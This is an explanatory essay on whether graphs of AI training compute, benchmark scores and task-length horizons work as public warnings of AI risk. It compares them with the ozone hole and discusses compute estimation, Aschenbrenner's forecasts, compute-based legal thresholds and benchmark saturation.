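# Do graphs of AI progress work as public warnings of AI risk?

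## What are AI progress graphs, and what would make one a warning signal?

AI progress graphs plot a measure of artificial intelligence over time to show how fast the technology is advancing. Three common measures are the amount of computation used to train a model, the scores models get on tests, and the length of the tasks they can complete. A graph of any of these is a capability curve, although computation contributes to ability and doesn't measure it directly. Researchers use the curves to track and forecast progress. Some people who worry about where AI is heading also use them to warn the public, but an accurate curve can still fail as a warning.

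Most of the curves follow frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, publishes widely used figures for it. In its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

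Test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score and compare models. Universities, non-profit groups and the AI companies themselves write benchmarks, and the usual graph shows the best score that any model had reached by each date. The scores are percentages, so the curve cannot rise past 100 however much models improve. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without reasoning, Epoch AI puts the pace at 6 points a year. An ECI point is hard to picture because it does not stand for a number of questions or an amount of working time.

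The graph of task lengths comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It covers agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a computer terminal. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the vertical axis shows each agent's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates the time horizon from results on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person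 would. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In its latest update on AI's ability to do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds in the rest of the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Reading the scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Training compute, for example, has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 5 after one year, 25 after two and 3,125 after five.

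The same pace can be expressed as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude a year, or as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a rise from 1 to 1,000 is three orders of magnitude. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year grows by log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude a year and doubles every (log 2)/(log *g*) years. For *g* = 5, that is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The table gives three of Epoch AI's growth rates in all three forms.

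| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys (since 2023) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The differences between the rows are larger than they look. A tenfold rise takes about 17 months at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but nearly six years at 0.17.

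Growth this fast is hard to show on an ordinary axis. The quantity that goes from 1 to 3,125 in five years has reached only 4% of its final height after three, so the line lies almost flat and then shoots up. Publishers often use a logarithmic scale instead, on which equal distances mean equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, the same line is straight and is 60% of the way up after three years. On *Old/New*, a site that includes a chart of Epoch's compute data, the writer Dror Poleg explains that each unit up the axis is a tenfold increase and that a straight line means exponential growth.

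A chart of the ECI has a linear axis, so a straight line on it means instead that the frontier gains about the same number of points each year. Someone who sees the two charts side by side will see two straight lines and has to check the axes to learn that one of them represents a ten-thousandfold increase since 2020.

### The ozone hole

The ozone hole is a useful standard for judging any of these graphs as a warning. Scientists measured something invisible, the public learned about it, and governments acted.

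A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could destroy that layer. For the next ten years the warning rested on fairly mild predictions. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) began from models that suggested only small changes in ozone for at least another decade. Those models described only latitude 30° north, but scientists had often accepted them by default as estimates for the whole planet.

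The three men worked for the British Antarctic Survey, whose staff had monitored ozone over Antarctica since 1957–58. Their records showed a steady fall each spring from some point in the 1970s. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over the Halley research station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, the British research funding agency. Jonathan Shanklin, who did much of the analysis, at first thought the decline was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest". Joe Farman, his superior, decided to publish after the drops in 1983 and 1984 were larger still. By then a second station a thousand miles away had also detected a decline, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 16 May 1985 and shocked other scientists, even though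 many of them had been predicting some ozone loss for a decade.

*Nature* printed a short technical paper about readings from the ground. The picture that most people remember came later, from space. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone across the whole region, and their October averages for 1979 to 1985 showed the lowest values over Antarctica falling by 40%. The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* traces the first dramatic depiction to an animated video that used this satellite record. It also notes that "hole" is a metaphor, because the layer thins every spring and then recovers. But a map with a dark patch over the South Pole is much easier to understand than a line graph, and people knew from the word "hole" what they were looking at. In West Germany, the news weekly *Der Spiegel* put the ozone hole on its cover in August 1987.

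The picture came with a short story in which a shield around the Earth wears thin, more ultraviolet light gets through, and more people get skin cancer. Each step is roughly right. The encyclopedia entry lists a higher risk of skin cancer among the effects of ozone loss, along with cataracts and weaker immune systems.

### Why the public grasped it

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar spent years studying why ozone loss caught on with the public and climate change did not, even though scientists' warnings about climate change were at least as dire. *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) starts from the paradox that as specialised knowledge grows, so does the amount that any one person does not know. Most people have no reason to learn atmospheric chemistry, and Ungar takes widespread scientific illiteracy as given. An environmental threat therefore has to reach people through something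 they already understand.

Ungar calls the ozone "shield" a bridging metaphor, a familiar image from popular culture that conveys an unfamiliar idea. Vice's *finding the right metaphor for apocalypse*, which summarises Ungar's argument, compares the ozone layer with the force shields around the starship in *Star Trek*. Anyone who had watched the programme knew that a ship is in danger when its shields fail. Climate change had no equivalent metaphor. The greenhouse comes closest, but a person has to know some physics to see why a greenhouse is alarming.

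Ungar's other explanation is that ozone loss became what he calls a hot crisis. The risk felt concrete, stirred strong emotion, and gave people something to talk about and do. Surprising news kept arriving and spread from one public arena to the next. Global warming had a similar chance in the hot summer of 1988, when strange weather seemed to support the scientists, but Ungar says that crisis fizzled.

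Ungar's account is an interpretation of two cases that differ in many ways besides their metaphors. CFCs came from a few industries, while carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything people burn. The account is more persuasive about why people understood and worried than about why governments succeeded, and Vice concedes that other factors affected the policy outcome.

People did not understand the ozone hole very well either. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016), an article in the magazine *Mètode*, reports that eight in ten Spaniards wrongly believed the hole was the key physical cause of climate change. In the popular version, pollution opens a hole, more sunlight comes in through it, and the planet heats up. Some people think the reverse, that climate change causes the hole. The image of a hole made ozone depletion so easy to grasp that people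 used it to explain climate change too.

### What came first

Governments were already negotiating over ozone before the satellite images appeared, so the images alone can't explain the treaty that limited CFCs. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention committed them to research and cooperation and set no limits on CFCs, but those who met in Vienna also agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol that might. Farman's paper came out that May, and the satellite images followed. The Montreal Protocol imposed limits in September 1987.

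So the ozone hole cannot explain the Vienna Convention. It may well have helped the Montreal Protocol, because it showed a measured loss where there had been only a forecast, but negotiations had begun before it was known. Some of the pressure dated back to 1974, when the warning came with a call for a boycott. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a review from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), includes a graph that shows the impact of that early campaign alongside the impact of the 1987 signing.

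### Four tests for a warning signal

The ozone case suggests four tests for a graph or image that is meant to warn the public.

1. People recognise it. Someone outside the field has seen it before, or at least knows what it is about.
2. They read it correctly. They can say what it measures and roughly how fast that is changing.
3. They take it to mean danger. They connect it with harm to themselves or to something they care about.
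4. It prompts action. Consumers, voters or officials do something they would not otherwise have done.

Some publishers of capability curves aren't trying to pass all four tests. Epoch AI offers data, research and advice to companies and governments, and it would be odd to fault a compute dashboard for not alarming the public. METR comes closer to accepting the tests, since it says it aims to inform the public about the risks as well as the capabilities of advanced AI.

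A signal can pass any one of these tests and fail the next. Shanklin read his own data correctly in the early 1980s and saw no danger in them. The Spaniards who blamed the hole for global warming recognised it and knew it was bad, but had the mechanism wrong. Whether this mistake matters depends on what people do about it. Someone who gives up spray cans to stop the planet warming has acted on the warning but missed the problem. The fourth test is the hardest to score, because action that comes after a picture may have other causes. For example, if Farman had published three months earlier, the Vienna Convention would look like a result of his work.

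## What do graphs of training compute show, and how were they used to argue that powerful AI is near?

Training compute is the easiest of the three measures to plot over a long period, because every model, however old, took some number of operations to train. Each dot on the graph stands for one model, with its release date along the bottom and the number of training operations up the side. The dots climb steeply, and people have used that climb to argue that much more capable AI is only a few years away. But the argument also requires a prediction of what models trained with a thousand times more operations will be able to do.

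### How the estimates work

Developers rarely publish the number of operations, so outsiders work it out in one of two ways. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

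The other method starts from the model. A language model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network runs forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. That gives a rule of thumb:

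training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and a training set of 30 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Only active parameters count because in many current models each token passes through only part of the network.

The formulas are simple, but the inputs are often guesses. The leading American companies mostly keep parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders infer them from prices, chip orders and how fast a model answers. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov showed how these guesses depend on one another in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. He had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. When Anthropic published an upper limit for most of its recent models, he considered a figure a quarter as large. To keep that figure consistent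 with Anthropic's prices, he also had to lower his guesses for active parameters (from 650 billion to 450 billion) and utilisation (from more than 60% to perhaps 40%), and assume a different number format on the chips.

Outsiders had overestimated training compute before. Willison (2025) quotes a correction by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published a piece on new models, Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

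A logarithmic scale limits the effect of such errors. A fourfold mistake moves a dot by 0.6 orders of magnitude, less than one year's rise at Epoch AI's current estimate of the growth rate. If outsiders guess too high by the same factor every year, the line sits too high but its slope is still right. The slope will be wrong if their guesses get worse over time, which is a real possibility now that developers publish less than they did in 2020.

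### The trend since 2012

OpenAI published the first famous version of the graph in *AI and Compute* (2018). In it, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They compared this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

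That pace did not last. Doubling every 3.4 months for eight years would multiply compute by about 300 million, while eight years at the rate Epoch AI now reports would multiply it by about 400,000. Part of the difference arises because the OpenAI chart ended at its highest point, AlphaGo Zero. This program for playing the board game Go used far more compute than most systems of its time, which made the trend line steeper.

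Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues compiled a longer record in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), covering 123 systems going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, close to the pace of Moore's Law, and roughly every six months after that, when deep learning took off. They also found a separate group of very large models that appeared around 2015. Sevilla and several of his co-authors later founded Epoch AI, which has continued the series.

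| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | since the 1970s | 24 months | 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | before 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5× |
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | 4× |
| Epoch AI, AI models | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

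Apart from the 2018 figure, the modern estimates agree well. The growth comes mainly from higher spending. Better chips can't be the main cause, because all the estimates are much faster than Moore's Law. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar of chips buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold yearly growth, which is nearly all of the growth in compute.

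This makes the compute curve harder to sustain than Moore's Law, which held for decades because each new generation of chips gave buyers more for the same price. Spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for that long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $15 billion after four years and more than $2 trillion after eight. Longer training runs, another source of growth, are also nearing a limit. Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

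### Counting the orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the compute curve to make an argument about the near future. His long essay *Situational Awareness* opens with a chapter on "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). His argument has five steps.

1. Training compute at the frontier grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.
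2. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same result. He counted this as another 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.
3. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which grows by about one order of magnitude a year.
4. Developers also remove limits that keep a model from using the ability it already has, which he called "unhobbling". They give it tools, let it reason before it answers, and turn it from a chatbot into an agent that can work on a project.
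5. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high-school student. A second jump of the same size would lead by 2027 to a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.

At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 100-fold in four years, so effective compute grows 10,000-fold. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A model four years later would take about 2.1 × 10²⁷, and would be as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁹ operations using the methods of 2023. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at around five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a range of three to six. He pointed out that a company that had needed three months to train GPT-4 could then train an equally good model in about a minute.

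Unhobbling has no natural unit. It could be counted as a further half order of magnitude a year, bringing the total to six orders of magnitude, but that number would be based on little more than an impression.

Aschenbrenner wrote that his conclusion "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", not faith in science fiction. This is true of the first three steps. Other people had measured the growth in compute, and there was decent evidence on algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for instance, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

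The fifth step relies on analogies instead of measurements. The essay's chart has effective compute on its vertical axis, and labels beside the line read "preschooler", "elementary schooler", "smart high schooler" and, further up, "automated AI researcher". Aschenbrenner matched the first three labels to past models and then extended the series to future ones. GPT-4 could pass law exams but failed at puzzles that a ten-year-old can solve, so no school year describes it well. Even if the first three labels are fair, they don't establish how much more compute it would take to get from a bright teenager to a working scientist. It could take four orders of magnitude, or eight, or more compute alone might not be enough.

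The labels also made the graph persuasive to people outside the field, because most people have watched a child grow up and few have a feeling for 10²⁷ operations. The labels are a bridging metaphor in Ungar's sense, as the ozone shield was. Unlike the shield, which described a known physical process, the school-year labels are a guess, shown on the same axis and in the same type as a measurement.

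### How the forecasts have scored

The essay's forecasts were specific enough to check, and a year later, in June 2025, most of the industrial ones were on course. Aschenbrenner's trend implied about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of about $320 billion, most of it apparently for AI. He had expected a leading company to have $10 billion a year in AI revenue by early 2025, and Microsoft reported $13 billion that January. The largest training clusters were smaller than his trend implied, with 100,000 to 150,000 H100-class chips rather than about 300,000.

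Hardware has since reached the scale his line required for 2026, a cluster equal to a million H100s. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is equal to 1.5 million H100s, although a company might not use a whole data centre for one training run.

The record for the training runs themselves is mixed. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, so xAI was ahead of the forecast. By November 2026 the forecast was 1.4 × 10²⁷, nearly three times Grok 4's compute. Someone may have trained a larger model in secret, but on the public record, training compute has fallen behind the forecast, though it was the quantity he was most confident about.

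Algorithms have improved faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put results from many benchmarks on one scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. That is 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, where Aschenbrenner had assumed 0.5. If we take these gains at face value and combine them with fivefold annual growth in compute, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Over four years that comes to about 800,000-fold, compared with 10,000-fold in the simple version of his argument. Both rates have wide error bars, and multiplying them compounds the errors, so the result is more useful as evidence that he did not overestimate growth than as a measurement of it.

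Unhobbling, the one part of Aschenbrenner's argument that he could not plot, may have mattered most. In November 2026 OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to reason or follow instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. The loss has been falling again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, which are forms of unhobbling. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

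Aschenbrenner's boldest forecast, that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, is close to coming true. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reads her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed that threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive projection implies superintelligence within a year. This is the same kind of argument as Aschenbrenner's, but it extrapolates from the speed of research and hardly relies on the size of training runs.

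### Why the graph has become a weaker signal

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That limit covers later training as well as pretraining, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

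Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Even so, a model from 2026 can be much more capable than Grok 4 despite being lower on the compute graph, so a reader who judged ability by compute alone would rank the two incorrectly.

Kaplan's disclosure also affects the other estimates. Researchers calculate efficiency gains by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. If recent models took less compute than the researchers assumed, efficiency must have improved faster than they calculated. Less of the progress would then have come from added compute, which outsiders can track through chip orders and power stations. More would have come from better algorithms and data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress and which companies mostly keep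 secret.

The two parts also can't be fully separated, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one change to a model's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company with a huge cluster may therefore gain more than a single figure such as sixfold a year suggests, and a university laboratory may gain much less.

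Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Most of the rest presumably goes on experiments and on running models for customers, which a graph of compute per training run doesn't include.

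The worst case for a warning signal is a curve that levels off while the danger keeps growing. This could happen soon. If training runs stop getting longer around 2027 and companies don't make up the difference with more chips, the compute curve will flatten. A newspaper could then cite the graph as evidence that AI is slowing down, even if capabilities rose faster that year than ever before.

### Laws that count operations

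Several governments have used an amount of training compute as a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

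There were good reasons to base thresholds on compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Compute is also hard to fake on a large scale, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. California added a revenue threshold for the same purpose. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, and left out models below the compute threshold.

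Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would drop below California's threshold almost at once and below the European one within about 15 months, so the law would no longer apply to a model with the same ability that worried legislators. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, in which case its own operation count leaves out much of the computation used to produce it.

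By Kaplan's figures, this has already happened in California, where most Claude models of 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The law still covers Anthropic if even one of its models meets the definition, because some duties apply to the developer as a whole. But Anthropic must publish a transparency report at release only for new frontier models, so on a plain reading the smaller Claude models don't need one.

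The disclosure matters more for international agreements, because many proposals rely on inspectors who count chips. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for them. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers share algorithmic advances openly, because it assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners thought, a secret project can use a smaller cluster, and a pause in development can't safely last as long. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Suppose that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this year's methods are three times as efficient. Copying it would still take 10²⁶ operations, which on the earlier assumptions means about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Inspectors might well notice a cluster of that size. After another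 year of sixfold efficiency gains, they would have to find a cluster of fewer than 5,000 chips.

Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold regularly, measuring something else, or dropping the threshold. In November 2026 California moved towards dropping it. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which wouldn't need a count of operations to determine who is covered.

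## What do benchmark graphs show, and why do they keep running out?

If a count of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, the obvious alternative is to test the model. The best-known graph of the results has one line for each benchmark, climbing towards a horizontal line marked "human". It comes from a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Douwe Kiela and colleagues on Dynabench, a platform for tests that people keep making harder as models improve. *Science* used the figure the following year. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors called the plot "hopelessly outdated" and drew new ones in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), a chart based on their work, shows results from 1998 to 2023 on tasks such as handwriting recognition.

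### Where the human line comes from

Benchmarks differ in how they award marks, so Kiela and his co-authors rescaled every result before they plotted it:

height = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

The first score is the best result that a benchmark's creators reported when they published the benchmark. The scale always sets this score at −1 and the human score at 0. Our World in Data uses the same scale multiplied by 100.

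If people score 90% on a test and the first system scored 60%, a model that scores 87% sits at −0.1, almost touching the human line. If the first system had scored 85%, the same 87% would sit at −0.6. The steepness of a line therefore depends partly on the first system's score, which the chart doesn't show.

The human score, though drawn as a single line, also depends on what "human level" means. Ten people might each solve half the puzzles in a set, with at least one person solving each puzzle. The human level is then 50% if it means a typical person's score, and 100% if it means what the group can solve between them.

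The three ARC-AGI tests show how much the definition can vary. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study by LeGris and colleagues (2024) that collected more than 1,700 attempts at these puzzles from 316 people, enough to estimate how well people do on the whole set. For the second version, the designers removed any evaluation puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Every remaining puzzle is therefore within human reach, but any one person might not be able to solve most of them.

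The third version replaces the puzzles with small game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a model needs to finish each level, compared with a baseline from the middle of the range of people's best runs. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, so it could finish many levels that way and still score close to zero.

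### How a test runs out

Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so every line on a benchmark graph has to flatten eventually. This is called saturation, and it begins before scores reach 100%. Two models that score 97% and 98% may differ greatly in ability, but only a few questions are left to separate them, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

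Scores near zero are not very informative either. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 generally treat anything below 5% as noise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains a trade-off in designing a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise, but only for models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range of ability but has fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

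Benchmarks have been running out for years. Models saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year of its release, and saturated SuperGLUE, the replacement that was meant to last, even faster. Stanford's AI Index team, which reports on the field each year, looked at about 50 benchmarks for 2022 and left some out because so little had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives the example of ImageNet, an image recognition test on which the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Anyone who relied on the older curves would have concluded that AI was levelling off just before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and brought AI to most people's attention.

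More recent tests have gone from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in about a year. The later scores in this table are all from OpenAI's Astra models.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) | 8 months |

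The first ARC-AGI had lasted much longer. In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described it as unbeaten after five years. A competition that year had raised the best score on its private puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, against a target of 85%. Later in December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a different hidden set. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, while *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3 was not a general intelligence and questions whether ARC-AGI can measure one.

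A harder version of ARC-AGI then came out. In May 2025 the released o3, on its medium setting, scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. A newspaper could have used either number that week to describe the model, making it look either halfway to the goal or barely started.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its top level. On launch day, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes it as the tier's ceiling. A more capable model can't score much higher, so the graph of Tier 4 scores is no longer a useful measure of progress.

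Whether ARC-AGI-3 has run out of room to measure progress depends on how it is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. That may be closer to how people use the product, but OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models that had run without the adapted setup. November's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup but 70.3% with the standard one, behind the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

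Benchmarks run out quickly partly because they influence what developers work on. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that benchmarks "do not only measure, but also steer progress", because a record on a well-known test brings recognition. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers can also run a test repeatedly while they build a model and see which changes raise the score. Models therefore probably improve faster on a famous benchmark than on work that nobody scores.

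### Leaked questions

A more troubling explanation for a high score is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. This can happen because many benchmarks are on the public web, where developers collect training text. A model trained on the answers can repeat them even if it cannot solve new problems of the same kind. Training on practice material that closely resembles the test can have a similar but milder effect.

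Keeping the questions secret, the usual defence, seems to work less well than one would hope. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that hiding the test data did not protect benchmarks from saturation, while benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer. If leaked answers were the main reason tests run out, secret tests should last longer than public ones. Either models are getting better at these tasks, or they are learning the style of question, which secrecy can't prevent. Secrecy is also imperfect, since testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

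Another defence is to test models on something new. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, an almost ten-year-old strategy video game that models have a lot of information about, and then repeated the test on the sequel, released this year. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Still, Astra did better at the new game than a model relying only on memorised strategy guides for the old one should have.

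### One scale for all the tests

The ECI is Epoch AI's attempt to keep the line going when individual tests run out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

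expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

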